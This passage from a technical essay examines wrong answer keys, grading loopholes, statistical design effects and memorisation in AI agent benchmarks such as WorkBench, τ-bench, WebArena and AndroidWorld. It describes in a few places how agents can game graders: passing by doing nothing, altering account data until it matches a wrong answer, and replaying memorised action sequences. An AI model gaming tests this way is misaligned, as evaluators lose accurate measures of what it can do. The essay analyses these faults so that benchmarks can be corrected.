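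Rewording the template before filling it makes such errors much easier to find. Hoang and colleagues reword each request after filling it, so their 400 ToolBench instances could have 400 different wordings to check. If each of the 30 templates had four wordings with placeholders, there would be only 120, and a person could read them all in an afternoon. A program can confirm that no placeholder is missing. CLEVR and WorkBench used a few fixed wordings per template. The drawback is less varied language, which matters if the evaluator wants to know how an agent handles unusual phrasing.

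When each instance needs its own wording, a second model can write down what the new request asks for, including conditions like "longer than", and a program can compare this with the template's original conditions. The second model will make mistakes too, so it is better suited to flagging requests for a person to read than to approving them.

### When the right answer changes

An answer key can become wrong between the time the program computes it and the time an agent takes the test. A film's genres rarely change, but its average rating can change daily, and the temperature in a city changes by the hour. Hoang and colleagues compute each key before the agent starts. Using their own tools protects them from outages, but a tool that is always available can still return data that changes.

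An outdated answer key can reverse what a test rewards. Suppose a program stored a film's rating as 8.4 last year and the rating is now 8.5. An agent that looks up the rating fails, while one that remembers the old figure from its training passes.

Freezing the data keeps stored answers correct, but an evaluator testing agents on a live service can't do that. The evaluator can instead store the solution path and run it at test time to get the answer. DigiWorld does something similar with its simulated apps. The answer to a question about the user's most recent transaction depends on the profile, so the grader reads the correct answer from the app's database when it checks the agent's reply.

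On a live service, the evaluator should run the solution path just before the agent starts and again just after it finishes. If both runs give the same result, that result is the answer key. If they differ, the answer changed during the attempt, and the evaluator can repeat the task or accept either result. If the path returns an error, the service is probably down or has changed its interface, and the attempt shouldn't count against the agent. If the agent can alter the data, the key should come from the run before it started, or from a copy the agent can't access. Otherwise, an agent could give a wrong account balance, transfer money until the balance matched, and pass.

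Running the solution path at test time keeps the answer keys current but makes scores harder to compare. Two agents tested a month apart may get tasks with different correct answers and even different difficulty, for example if a search that used to return one film now returns three. Testing both agents in the same hour avoids most of this problem. The feasibility checks also have to run again, because a value that worked last month may no longer exist in the data.

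## 2025 and 2026: audits find wrong answer keys

The declined meeting with Ben Okafor in the calendar example showed how a correctly computed answer key can still be wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers checked well-known agent benchmarks task by task and found many wrong keys, some computed by programs and others written by hand. On one benchmark, the corrections changed which agent ranked first.

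### Passing by doing nothing

In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who build or use tests of agents. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity, and how a benchmark's makers report results. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. The makers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in the benchmark's design or code.

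τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, has a fault in task validity. Some of its customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and change nothing, so the state check also passes an agent that returns an empty response. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the shop set. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%.

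WebArena passes some answers that should fail. On impossible tasks, where the agent should report that there is no answer, the model judge accepts an empty reply. WebArena's text matching also accepts an answer that surrounds the right words with irrelevant material. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults overstate agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

A better judge would fix WebArena's problem with empty replies. τ-bench needs a different fix, because comparing databases cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from inaction. The evaluator has to require something more, such as a message that gives the customer the reason for the refusal.

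WorkBench has the same weakness, though it was not among the ten benchmarks. An agent that does nothing scores 18%, because 122 of the 690 original tasks need no change. Three of the five agents that Styles and colleagues tested in 2024 scored lower than this with all 26 tools available. Mixtral scored 16%, and GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B scored 0% because the tool descriptions were too long for them to process. An agent can also pass these 122 tasks by mistake. The GPT-4 agent often took no action because it left out the keyword that triggers a tool call, and on these tasks taking no action is correct.

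Deleting tasks that require no action would leave a test unable to catch models that act when they shouldn't. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) gives the example of a request to check whether Dmitri has overdue tasks and, if so, to book a meeting about them. Dmitri has two unfinished tasks due that day but none overdue, and one model booked the meeting anyway.

Reporting separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that don't keeps the results of both without inflating the score. GPT-4's 43% in 2024 amounts to about 297 of the 690 tasks. If it passed all 122 tasks that needed no change, it completed only about 31% of the 568 that did.

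### What WorkBench's authors corrected

Styles and Miller, who co-wrote the original WorkBench paper, corrected the benchmark in June 2026 and ran 24 models on it. Each of the three assumptions behind a templated grade had failed for some tasks. Some requests did not match what the function computed, some tasks were impossible, and some comparisons rejected correct work.

Several errors were mismatches between the request and the function that computed the answer key. One placeholder always displayed "more than", but the function sometimes computed the key for "less than". An agent asked to book a meeting if visits exceeded 50 could then be graded against a key computed for fewer than 50, and fail for following the request. The key for one email task included a subject line that nobody could have worked out from the request.

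Another mismatch involved phrases like "the last seven days". The function subtracted the full number of days from today's date instead of one fewer. WorkBench sets today's date to 30 November 2023, so the last seven days, including today, begin on 24 November, but the function started on 23 November and covered eight days. The error changed the answer keys of only a handful of tasks, presumably because the extra day matters only if something relevant happened on it.

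A third error affected a request about the person with the fewest overdue tasks. The function counted overdue tasks only for people who had any, then picked the person with the lowest count. If Nadia has one overdue task, Kofi has three and Carlos has none, the function picks Nadia, but the correct answer is Carlos.

The search tool made some tasks impossible. To assign work to the person with the fewest or most tasks, an agent has to count everyone's tasks. The project board holds 300 tasks, but each search returned at most five, and no tool listed the people. The function that produces the answer key reads the whole table, so it still produced a key. Styles and Miller raised the limit for this search to 200. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers supply an automatic solver to show that tasks can be solved as set up, but a solver would have exposed this fault only if it had to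 use the agent's tools.

A single value could also make a task impossible. One request told the agent to push back the user's first meeting by two hours and added that no meeting should end after 18:00. The delay moved the end of the meeting to 18:30, so an agent that correctly refused was marked as failing. Styles and Miller now limit the delay so that the meeting ends by 18:00, which changed only that task.

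The largest group of errors, affecting 56 tasks, came from comparing the file names of charts. WorkBench's website data end on 29 November, but its clock is set to 30 November. An agent asked to plot visits since a certain date can end the chart on either day and produce the same picture. The tool puts the end date in the chart's file name, and the grader compared file names, so it failed charts that ended on 30 November. Both file names were equally correct, although Styles and colleagues had described the correct outcome of every WorkBench task as "unique and unambiguous".

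Ten requests to send an email displayed each line break as the characters `\n`. The answer keys contained real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten tasks.

### How far the corrections moved WorkBench scores

The wording or the key changed in 56 of the 690 tasks, or 8%. Styles and Miller put the total at 90 to 95 tasks, about 14%, when they include other fixes that let correct attempts pass, such as corrections to customer data and grading that ignores the order of changes. That total may leave out some of the 56 chart tasks, where only the scoring rule changed. If the chart tasks were separate from the 56 tasks with new wording or keys, the total would be at least 112.

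Styles and Miller tested GPT-4 on both versions of the benchmark with the same resampling. Its score rose from 49% to 57%, which they attribute to the benchmark being fairer. Part of the rise may have come from the benchmark also becoming easier, because they rewrote the tool descriptions to list permitted values and result limits, which agents previously had to discover by trial.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the corrected version, at 97.7%. The 55-point gap between that score and GPT-4's original 43% overstates how much models have improved. Retries account for 6 of those points and the corrections for another 8. The other 41 or so reflect both newer models and a change in how agents call tools. In 2024 a program had to extract each call from the model's text, while in 2026 the models used their built-in format for tool calls.

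An agent's high score is also evidence that most of the keys are correct. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, so at most about 16 keys can have rejected its correct work. This is stronger evidence than a successful run of the function, because the agent started from the request. But the tasks and keys have been public since 2024, so a model may have learned some of them in training, including any wrong keys. Styles and Miller kept no private tasks to test for this, and they treat the improvement over time as an upper bound on real progress.

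Wrong answer keys matter more as agents improve. In 2024 the best agent failed more than half the tasks, so a few unfair failures were easy to overlook. If correct work can be marked wrong on 14% of tasks, a perfect agent could score as low as 86%. On the corrected version, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5, which scored 84.3%, is also about 14 points.

### τ-bench Verified: the ranking changes

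τ-bench's tasks don't come from templates, so its errors show what can go wrong when people write each task singly. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed all 165 tasks and released a corrected set called τ-bench Verified. They list corrections to the expected actions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and 18 of the 115 shop tasks.

In one shop task, the customer wanted to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the answer key called for exchanging the item for itself, which the shop's policy forbids. In one airline task, the key called for giving a $150 certificate to a passenger with a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the passenger changes or cancels the reservation, and this passenger wanted to do neither. Other corrections allow several right results. For example, one original key accepted a new booking only with no checked bags, while the corrected key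 accepts 0, 3, 6 or 9 checked bags.

Some of the listed corrections could not have changed a grade, such as those that only remove a call to a calculator or allow two orders to be cancelled in either sequence. Neither change affects the final data that τ-bench compares. This fits the maximum scores that Cuadron and colleagues give for the original tasks, about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. If all 24 airline faults and 18 shop faults had blocked correct agents, the maximum scores would have been 52% and 84%.

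Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 airline instructions and 53 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. One told the simulated customer to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the answer key accepted only one. They extended these instructions, then compared three models on the old and new versions, averaging the results of three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
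|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last to first, gaining 34 points while Qwen3 gained 9. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so the small gaps between models on the original version could be chance, but the difference between those two gains is too large to dismiss as easily. The original faults evidently hurt some models much more than others, so adding the same amount to every model's score wouldn't have corrected the results. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correct keys and how much from clearer instructions.

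Even with better keys, an agent can still pass some tasks by doing nothing. In the published list, four airline tasks whose keys had required no change now require one, and at least three that had required a change no longer do.

Another response is to drop the faulty tasks. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. Princeton HAL bases its main results on a set without them. Dropping tasks is quicker than repairing them, but it leaves only 26, so each is worth almost four percentage points of the score.

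The errors also carried over to τ²-bench, which, according to Cuadron and colleagues, kept the airline and shop tasks without updating them. In March 2026 the maintainers of τ-bench released τ³-bench, with corrected task sets. According to *tau bench explained*, a guide from the software vendor Future AGI, that release included more than 75 task fixes. A τ-bench score is therefore hard to interpret unless its source names the version.

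### WebArena Verified and the errors that remain

Within about a year of WebArena's release, other researchers were correcting the answers that its annotators had found by hand. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) selected 165 tasks with different templates for a smaller test, WebArena-Lite, and amended 39 of them. One question asks which customer has completed the fifth-highest number of orders. The original answer was Jane Doe, and the corrected answer is Matt Baker. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent that operates computers, reports a separate review that corrected 71 labels in WebArena.

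El hattami, Thakkar, Chapados and Pal went further in *WebArena Verified*, released in December 2025. They audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous requests and replaced the text matching. An agent now returns its answer as structured data, and a program converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form before comparing them. In an example on the benchmark's site, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly order counts under "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The program converts these to full lowercase month names, which match the key.

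The agent must also state what kind of work it did and whether it succeeded. If it can't finish, it must give a specific reason, such as "not found", whereas the original used "N/A" for every impossible task. This prevents some undeserved passes. On some tasks that required data, the original grader passed an agent that only opened the right page, but the new one fails it because it never retrieved the data.

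El hattami and colleagues tested one agent and found that the new version reduced false negatives (correct runs that the grader fails) by about 11%. This does not mean that the agent's score rose by 11 points.

ServiceNow's grader works from the agent's answer and a saved record of its network traffic, so an evaluator who fixes a fault in the grader can regrade old runs without rerunning the agents. This doesn't work if the wording of the request has changed, because the agent was responding to the old wording. Frozen data can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the other 23 needed a collection of Wikipedia pages that its researchers couldn't download.

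WebArena-Lite still had grading problems after its 39 amendments. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the runs that the automatic grader failed. The runs came from GPT-5.5 in four set-ups with different guidance and step limits. In each set-up, the reviewers found 9 to 14 real successes among the failures, which raised its score by 5.5 to 8.5 points. The best score rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. Causes of the wrong grades included strict answer formats and changes that the final check missed.

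These errors distorted a comparison between step limits. In one pair of set-ups, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps appeared to reduce the number of completed tasks from 49 to 43. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so grading errors caused nearly all of the apparent drop.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise a score. Zhu and colleagues found errors that made scores too high, because WebArena passed agents that hadn't done the task. An audit has to sample both passes and failures to estimate an agent's true success rate.

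### Error rates in templated and hand-written tasks

| Benchmark | Source of the keys | Tasks corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | a function for each template | 56 of 690 | 8% |
| WebArena, reviewed for *Surfer 2* | people | 71 of 812 | 9% |
| τ-bench, shop | people | 18 of 115 | 16% |
| WebArena-Lite | people | 39 of 165 | 24% |
| τ-bench, airline | people | 24 of 50 | 48% |

WorkBench has the lowest rate, but the rates are only roughly comparable. The WorkBench figure includes changes to wording, the τ-bench figures cover only the expected actions, and some of the WebArena-Lite amendments changed only the method of comparison. The team that built WorkBench also audited it, and outsiders might have found more. τ-bench's airline tasks also involve a long policy and a conversation, so there is more to get wrong.

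Even so, nothing here suggests that writing keys by hand is safer, and careful procedures don't guarantee good keys. BIRD is a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. Its annotators worked double-blind and experts then reviewed the results, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) still found pervasive annotation errors in a subset of it.

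Hand-written tests can also break after release. XLANG, the group behind the desktop benchmark OSWorld, reports fixing more than 300 issues in it. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser no longer worked properly because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome section by 28 points.

### One faulty template, ten wrong grades

Errors in templated tasks come in groups. WorkBench makes ten tasks from each template, so one faulty template can move a score by 10/690, or 1.4 percentage points. Ten unrelated mistakes in hand-written tasks could move a score as much, but they would tend to affect different agents on different tasks and partly cancel out in a comparison, whereas a faulty template penalises the same habit in all ten of its tasks.

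A fault shared by several of WorkBench's chart templates can have a large effect on scores. Suppose two agents draw identical charts, except that one always ends them on the last day with data and the other on the current day. On the original benchmark, the second agent could fail 56 tasks that the first passes, a gap of 8.1 points between two equally good agents. Making 100 instances of each template would not shrink the gap, because the new instances would repeat the error.

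The same structure makes errors easier to repair. Styles and Miller corrected the calculation for "the last N days" and regenerated the keys without searching the emails and calendar again for each task. One change to the comparison fixed all 56 chart tasks. An auditor can check WorkBench by reading 69 templates and their functions, while Cuadron and colleagues had to review τ-bench's 165 tasks one at a time. However, the repaired benchmark is a new version, so older agents must be rerun on it before their scores can be compared with newer ones.

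Reading one instance of each template is not enough to find these faults. The "more than" error appeared only when the function used "less than", the counting error only when somebody had no overdue tasks, and the 18:00 error only for one meeting. An auditor therefore has to choose values that test each template's edge cases: both sides of each condition, a count of zero, a tie, and the first and last days in the data. For each resulting instance, someone who hasn't seen the function should work out the answer from the request, using only the agent's tools, and compare it with the key.

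## 2026: many instances of one template are not many independent tests

Even when every answer key is correct, ten instances of one template give an evaluator less information than ten unrelated tasks. An agent that can cancel the next meeting with Nadia can probably cancel the next one with Carlos too, so the first result partly predicts the second. Changing the names may also do less to prevent memorised solutions than evaluators assume. *K^2-Agent* (2026), for example, reports results on AndroidWorld and describes the benchmark's random values as a way to "prevent solution memorization". Research from 2026 is relevant to both problems.

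### What ten instances are worth

Let *r* be the correlation between an agent's results on two instances of the same template. It is 0 if passing one makes passing the other no more likely than usual, and 1 if the agent always passes both or fails both. With *m* instances of each template, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for the same number of independent tasks, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

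design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The 1 stands for a task's own variance, and each of the *m* − 1 other tasks from the same template adds a further share *r*. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

WorkBench has 69 templates with ten instances each. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 690 tasks give about as much information as 125 independent ones. If an agent passes 80% of the tasks, treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 690), or 1.5 points. The correct figure is 3.6 points, which widens the 95% interval from 77–83% to 73–87%.

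Adding instances of each template soon stops helping. With 100 instances per template, WorkBench would have 6,900 tasks but be equivalent to only 137 independent ones, and no number of instances could raise that above 69 / 0.5 = 138. Writing 138 templates with five instances each would keep the total at 690 tasks but make them equivalent to 230 independent ones. AndroidWorld can generate new values indefinitely, but at the same correlation its 116 templates would be equivalent to at most 232 independent tasks.

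The larger standard error applies to claims about office requests in general, of which the 69 templates are a sample. People who quote a benchmark score are usually making this kind of claim. If an evaluator only wants to know how the agent would do on the same 69 templates with new values, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, because differences in difficulty between templates no longer add to it.

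### How strong the correlation is

Styles and colleagues defended WorkBench's ten instances per template by noting that GPT-4 passed all ten or none on only 15 of the 69 templates. They concluded that the tasks within a template were diverse enough to evaluate an agent.

The result shows that the instances are not copies of each other, since copies would nearly always pass or fail together, but also that they are far from independent. If GPT-4 had passed each task independently with a probability of 43%, its overall score, the expected number of templates with all instances right or all wrong would have been about 0.3 out of 69. The actual number was about 50 times as high.

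If success rates across templates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, then fifteen all-or-nothing templates imply an *r* of roughly 0.36. The 690 tasks would then give about as much information as 160 independent ones. This estimate is for one agent from 2024, and other agents will have other correlations.

Some values do change what an agent has to do. A request to book a catch-up with someone "if we haven't met this week" requires either a booking or no action, depending on the name. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks that required no action and 36% of the rest, so such differences probably explain some of the mixed results within templates. Ten instances test more when their values lead to different actions than when they all lead to the same one.

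AppWorld allows a similar estimate because its stricter score is the share of scenarios (templates) in which an agent completes every instance. The GPT-5.5 agent that passed 85.3% of individual tasks completed 70.6% of scenarios. If results on the three instances of each scenario were independent, it would have completed 0.853³, or 62%. Under the same beta assumption, the difference implies an *r* of about 0.3. With three instances per template, the design effect is only 1.6, so AppWorld's 750 tasks are equivalent to about 470 independent ones, nearly three times the equivalent number for WorkBench.

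The stricter measure gives each scenario a single pass or fail, so an evaluator can use the ordinary standard error formula without estimating *r*. But it measures consistency, and the score depends on the number of tasks per scenario. The same agent would complete fewer scenarios if each had ten tasks.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

Benchmarks often have more than two levels. In DigiWorld, apps contain templates, each template has many configurations (combinations of values, stored data, visual theme and starting screen), and an agent may attempt each configuration several times. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, researchers at Meta handle this with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the results themselves. Theirs works as follows:

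1. Average the results within each app, then average across the apps. This is the benchmark score.
2. Within each app, draw as many templates as the app has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. For each drawn template, draw in the same way from its values, sets of stored data, themes and starting screens.
4. For each resulting configuration, draw from the agent's repeated runs.
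5. Recompute the benchmark score from the drawn results.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a thousand times. The middle 95% of the recomputed scores is the 95% interval.

Suppose an app has three templates, on which an agent scores 100%, 60% and 20%, an average of 60%. One draw might include the first template twice and the third once, for an average of 73%. Another might include the second once and the third twice, for an average of 33%. If the evaluator resampled only the repeated runs, every draw would include all three templates, and the interval would not reflect how much the score depends on which templates the designers happened to write.

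To test the method, the researchers simulated agents whose true scores they knew. Each experiment had 15 apps, eight templates per app, 27 configurations per template and three runs per configuration, for a total of 9,720. They took the size of the differences between apps, templates and configurations from real DigiWorld results. Over many experiments, a correct 95% interval should contain the true score 95% of the time.

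| What the bootstrap resampled | Intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and templates | 95% |

The first result is so poor because success rates for templates within the same app had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With 120 templates, that variation alone means that choosing a different set can shift the overall score by about two points. Chance variation across the 9,720 runs adds only about half a point, so an interval based on runs alone is much too narrow.

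The test favoured the method because the simulated data had exactly the nested structure it assumes. The effect of ignoring templates also depends on how much they differ. In another simulation, where the standard deviation across templates was only 8 points, intervals from resampling runs alone contained the true score 60% of the time. The full method's intervals contained it every time, so they were wider than necessary.

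Running a configuration only a few times causes a separate problem. If an agent passes three times out of three, the usual textbook formula gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100% for its success rate. The researchers found in a simulation that, with three runs, intervals from this formula contained the true rate only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 44% to 100% for the same result and contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

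On DigiWorld, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, and the researchers concluded that the difference between the models was not meaningful. Overlap alone is weak evidence for that, because both models attempted the same templates. A hard template lowers both scores, which widens both intervals without affecting the gap between the scores. An evaluator comparing two agents should instead bootstrap the difference between their scores on each template.

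The method also never resamples apps, because the researchers regard DigiWorld's 15 apps as a chosen set, not a random sample. Its intervals therefore don't cover an agent's performance in other apps.

### A script that passes without looking at the screen

The same researchers showed that a fixed test may require little of an agent. They recorded the taps, clicks and keystrokes from a model's successful runs, then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats them in order without checking the screen.

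| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld always start a task from the same state, so the same actions usually have the same effect. DigiWorld changes the configuration between runs, so the recorded taps mostly land in the wrong place. The MobileWorld scores cover 96 of its 201 tasks because the researchers could not run the others reliably.

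The script can beat the model it copies for a simple reason. Suppose the model passes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the researchers record *k* independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*. Otherwise there is at least one success to store, and on a perfectly repeatable task, replaying it always succeeds. The script therefore passes the task with probability

1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

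The average of this probability over all tasks is pass@k, the expected share of tasks that the model passes at least once in *k* attempts. (τ-bench's pass^k instead requires success in all *k*.) If a model passes a task 30% of the time, a script built from five recorded attempts has an 83% chance of passing it. As the number of attempts grows, the script's expected score approaches 100%, provided the model has some chance of passing each task.

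The researchers infer that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence of actions. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that knowing the sequence is enough to pass. The recordings came from a model that worked from screenshots, and nothing in the experiment indicates that it had memorised the sequences. But a high score on a fixed test can't rule out memorisation, particularly for agents trained on its tasks.

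The script's 6.9% on DigiWorld is also weaker evidence of protection against memorisation than it appears. A blind script fails if a button moves, whatever the request, but an agent that remembers the procedure and can read the screen would have little trouble finding the button. Because DigiWorld changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much protection came from new values alone.

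### Adapting a stored solution to new values

Agents that call tools don't even have to find the button. In the calendar example, an agent could have memorised that it should look up the contact and then request the next event that lists that contact. Given a new name, it only has to copy the name from the request into the first call. The random name makes a memorised answer useless, but the memorised steps still work because they take the name as an input, just as the template does.

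Bai, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Reuse, Rewrite, or Reject*, built a system that does this on phones to make agents faster at repeated tasks. It records the steps of a successful run and marks details such as times and quantities as slots. When a similar request arrives, the system reuses each stored step that still fits the request and the screen. If only a value has changed, it rewrites the step with the new value. Otherwise it rejects the step and has the agent's model decide what to do.

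For example, suppose a recorded run sets a 10-minute timer and the new request is for 15 minutes. The system can reuse the steps that open the timer, but it rewrites the step that enters the duration and checks that the screen shows 15 minutes before moving on.

Bai and colleagues tested five agents on AndroidWorld. On tasks where an agent's model had already produced a successful run to record, the system completed 94.0% to 97.7%. Between 82.0% and 87.5% of the actions came from stored steps, with no call to the model. Only some of the requests had different values from the recorded ones, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing values.

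A test on real phones came closer, because every request in one group changed a value. Plain replay succeeded on 44% to 54% of these tasks, depending on the agent, while the full system succeeded on 93% to 98%. Part of the gain came from the model taking over when a stored step no longer fitted, which plain replay did not allow. But stored steps still supplied 71% to 80% of the actions, so most of each procedure carried over to the new value.

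This ability is useful to someone who sets timers every day. But if a benchmark's templates are public, an agent could pass new instances in the same way, and its score would be poor evidence that it can work out how to do an unfamiliar task.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, measured how much of an agent's training carries over. They trained a small open model by reinforcement learning, which has the agent attempt tasks and makes its successful behaviour more likely. They split AndroidWorld into training and test tasks in three different ways, and compared the results with those of models that had learned only from recorded examples.

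| What was new in the test | Test tasks | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | 234 from 78 templates | 26.1% |
| Templates, in familiar apps | 54 from 18 templates | 15.7% |
| Apps and templates | 48 from 16 templates | 8.3% |

We would expect this pattern if much of the training taught procedures for particular templates, but the tests with new templates are small. If *r* is 0.36, as estimated for WorkBench, 54 tasks from 18 templates give about as much information as 31 independent tasks, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Comparing models on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty, but the three rows use different tasks, so the exact differences between rows are unreliable.

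Gu and colleagues also had to discard 38 of AndroidWorld's 116 templates because changing the random seed did not produce distinct tasks. Random values therefore offer no protection for about a third of the benchmark. One AndroidWorld request given as an example in *K^2-Agent*, to record an audio clip and save it, contains no value to change.

### What a drop on new values can reveal

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues had already compared old and new values in school arithmetic. For GSM-Symbolic, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 language models tested did consistently worse on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability. Others took the drop as a sign that models had memorised GSM8K, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*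 still described it that way in November 2026.

Some later evidence supports this reading. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with reasoning and weakened it in four models. The models' accuracy then fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, as expected if they could answer some GSM8K problems from memory.

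But the drop was less general than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison with 20 of the original models. They resampled the 100 templates as whole units, instead of the 5,000 individual variants, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 models.

They also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which made some of the arithmetic harder. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. There were only two models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

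This doesn't rule out memorisation in the other models. With only 100 original problems, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. All 20 models were also small by current standards, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current leading models.

*LPDS* (2026) builds on the same templates, adding more names and objects but keeping GSM-Symbolic's number ranges. More values to choose from would not by themselves correct the shift towards larger numbers.

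The same confusion can arise in a test of tool use. If the old instances ask about colleagues with three meetings and the new ones about colleagues with forty, agents will do worse on the new ones even if they have memorised nothing. An evaluator should match the two sets on features such as the number of records to search and the number of actions required.

If the sets match, a lower score on new values is evidence that the agent had memorised something about the old ones. Equal scores don't show that it solves each task from scratch, because an agent with a memorised procedure would score equally well on both.

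### Hidden templates

To detect memorised procedures, an evaluator has to keep whole templates private. One way is to write a pool of templates and randomly assign half to a private set before releasing the benchmark. Random assignment makes the halves equally difficult on average. If an agent later does much better on the public half, it has probably learned those particular templates.

The comparison needs many templates, for the same reason that WorkBench's 690 tasks provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose each half has 69 templates with ten instances each, an agent passes about 80%, and *r* is 0.36. Chance alone could then produce a gap of almost 9 points between the halves. With 100 instances of each template, it could still produce a gap of about 8 points.

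The private templates also have to differ from the public ones in their solution paths. An agent that had memorised a procedure for CRMArena's questions about handling time, for example, could easily adapt it to the nearly identical questions about transfers. It would have even less trouble with a question that had been reworded but kept the same solution path.

Direct evidence that current agents depend on familiar templates is mixed. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tested 13 phone agents, including several that their developers had tuned on AndroidWorld's templates. In AndroidWorld's own apps, the agents averaged 46.0% on AndroidWorld's templates and 45.2% on newly written ones. If the agents had relied heavily on memorised templates, the gap would probably have been larger, unless the new templates were easier.

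Moving to unfamiliar apps of the same kind had a much larger effect. The average fell to 32.7% on the AndroidWorld templates and 31.4% on the new ones. Agents may depend more on knowing an app than on knowing a template, and testing with hidden templates in familiar apps would not reveal this. According to *Position* (2026), AppWorld's "challenge" tasks do require tools from apps that an agent first encounters during the test.

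## 2026: starting from tool sequences to widen coverage

A templated test covers only the patterns of tool use that its authors wrote into the templates, and generating more instances doesn't add new ones. If an evaluator fills the calendar template with a thousand names, the solution is still to look up a contact and then find that contact's next event. A template can have branches, such as a request to book a catch-up "if we haven't met this week", but only those its author included.

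In May 2026, researchers at the Technion and IBM Research proposed a way to measure that range in *A Matter of TASTE*. They describe each task by its tool sequence, the ordered list of tool names in its solution path, without arguments. "When is my next meeting with Ana?" and "When is my next meeting with Ben?" have the same sequence, `find_contact` then `next_event`. A set of tasks has good coverage if its sequences differ in structure and reflect common patterns of tool use.

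By this measure, tasks written by people can be quite narrow. The 50 airline tasks in the corrected version of τ-bench use only 30 different tool sequences. They contain 20 different pairs of consecutive tools, while the airline's 14 or so tools could form almost 200. Many of the roughly 90% of pairs that are missing would make no sense, but probably not all of them.

Task writers usually imagine a customer with a problem, then work out the tool calls that solve it. The TASTE method (Task Synthesis from Tool Sequence Evolution) reverses this order. It first chooses a varied set of tool sequences, then has a language model invent, for each sequence, a customer who would need it.

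### Sampling sequences that could make sense

Picking tools at random would produce varied but mostly nonsensical sequences, such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. A language model judged only 6.7% of random airline sequences plausible, so TASTE learns which combinations to avoid.

It uses an n-gram model, which chooses each item in a sequence by looking only at the few items before it. Here the items are tool names, and the model looks at the previous two. It keeps two tables of counts, *C*⁺ for combinations in plausible sequences and *C*⁻ for combinations in implausible ones. Let *c* be the previous two tools and *t* a candidate for the next. The model first turns each table into a score:

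*S*⁺(*t* | *c*) = (*C*⁺(*c*, *t*) + *a*) / (*C*⁺(*c*) + *ma*)

*C*⁺(*c*, *t*) is the number of times *t* followed *c* in plausible sequences, *C*⁺(*c*) is the total for all tools that followed *c*, and *m* is the number of tools. The small constant *a*, set to 0.1, keeps the score of an untried combination above zero. *S*⁻ is the same calculation on the other table. The probability of choosing *t* is then proportional to

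( *S*⁺(*t* | *c*) / *S*⁻(*t* | *c*)^*b* )^*T*

where *b*, set to 1, controls how much the implausible examples count. The exponent *T* starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training, so the model at first strongly favours the best-scoring tools and later spreads its choices more widely.

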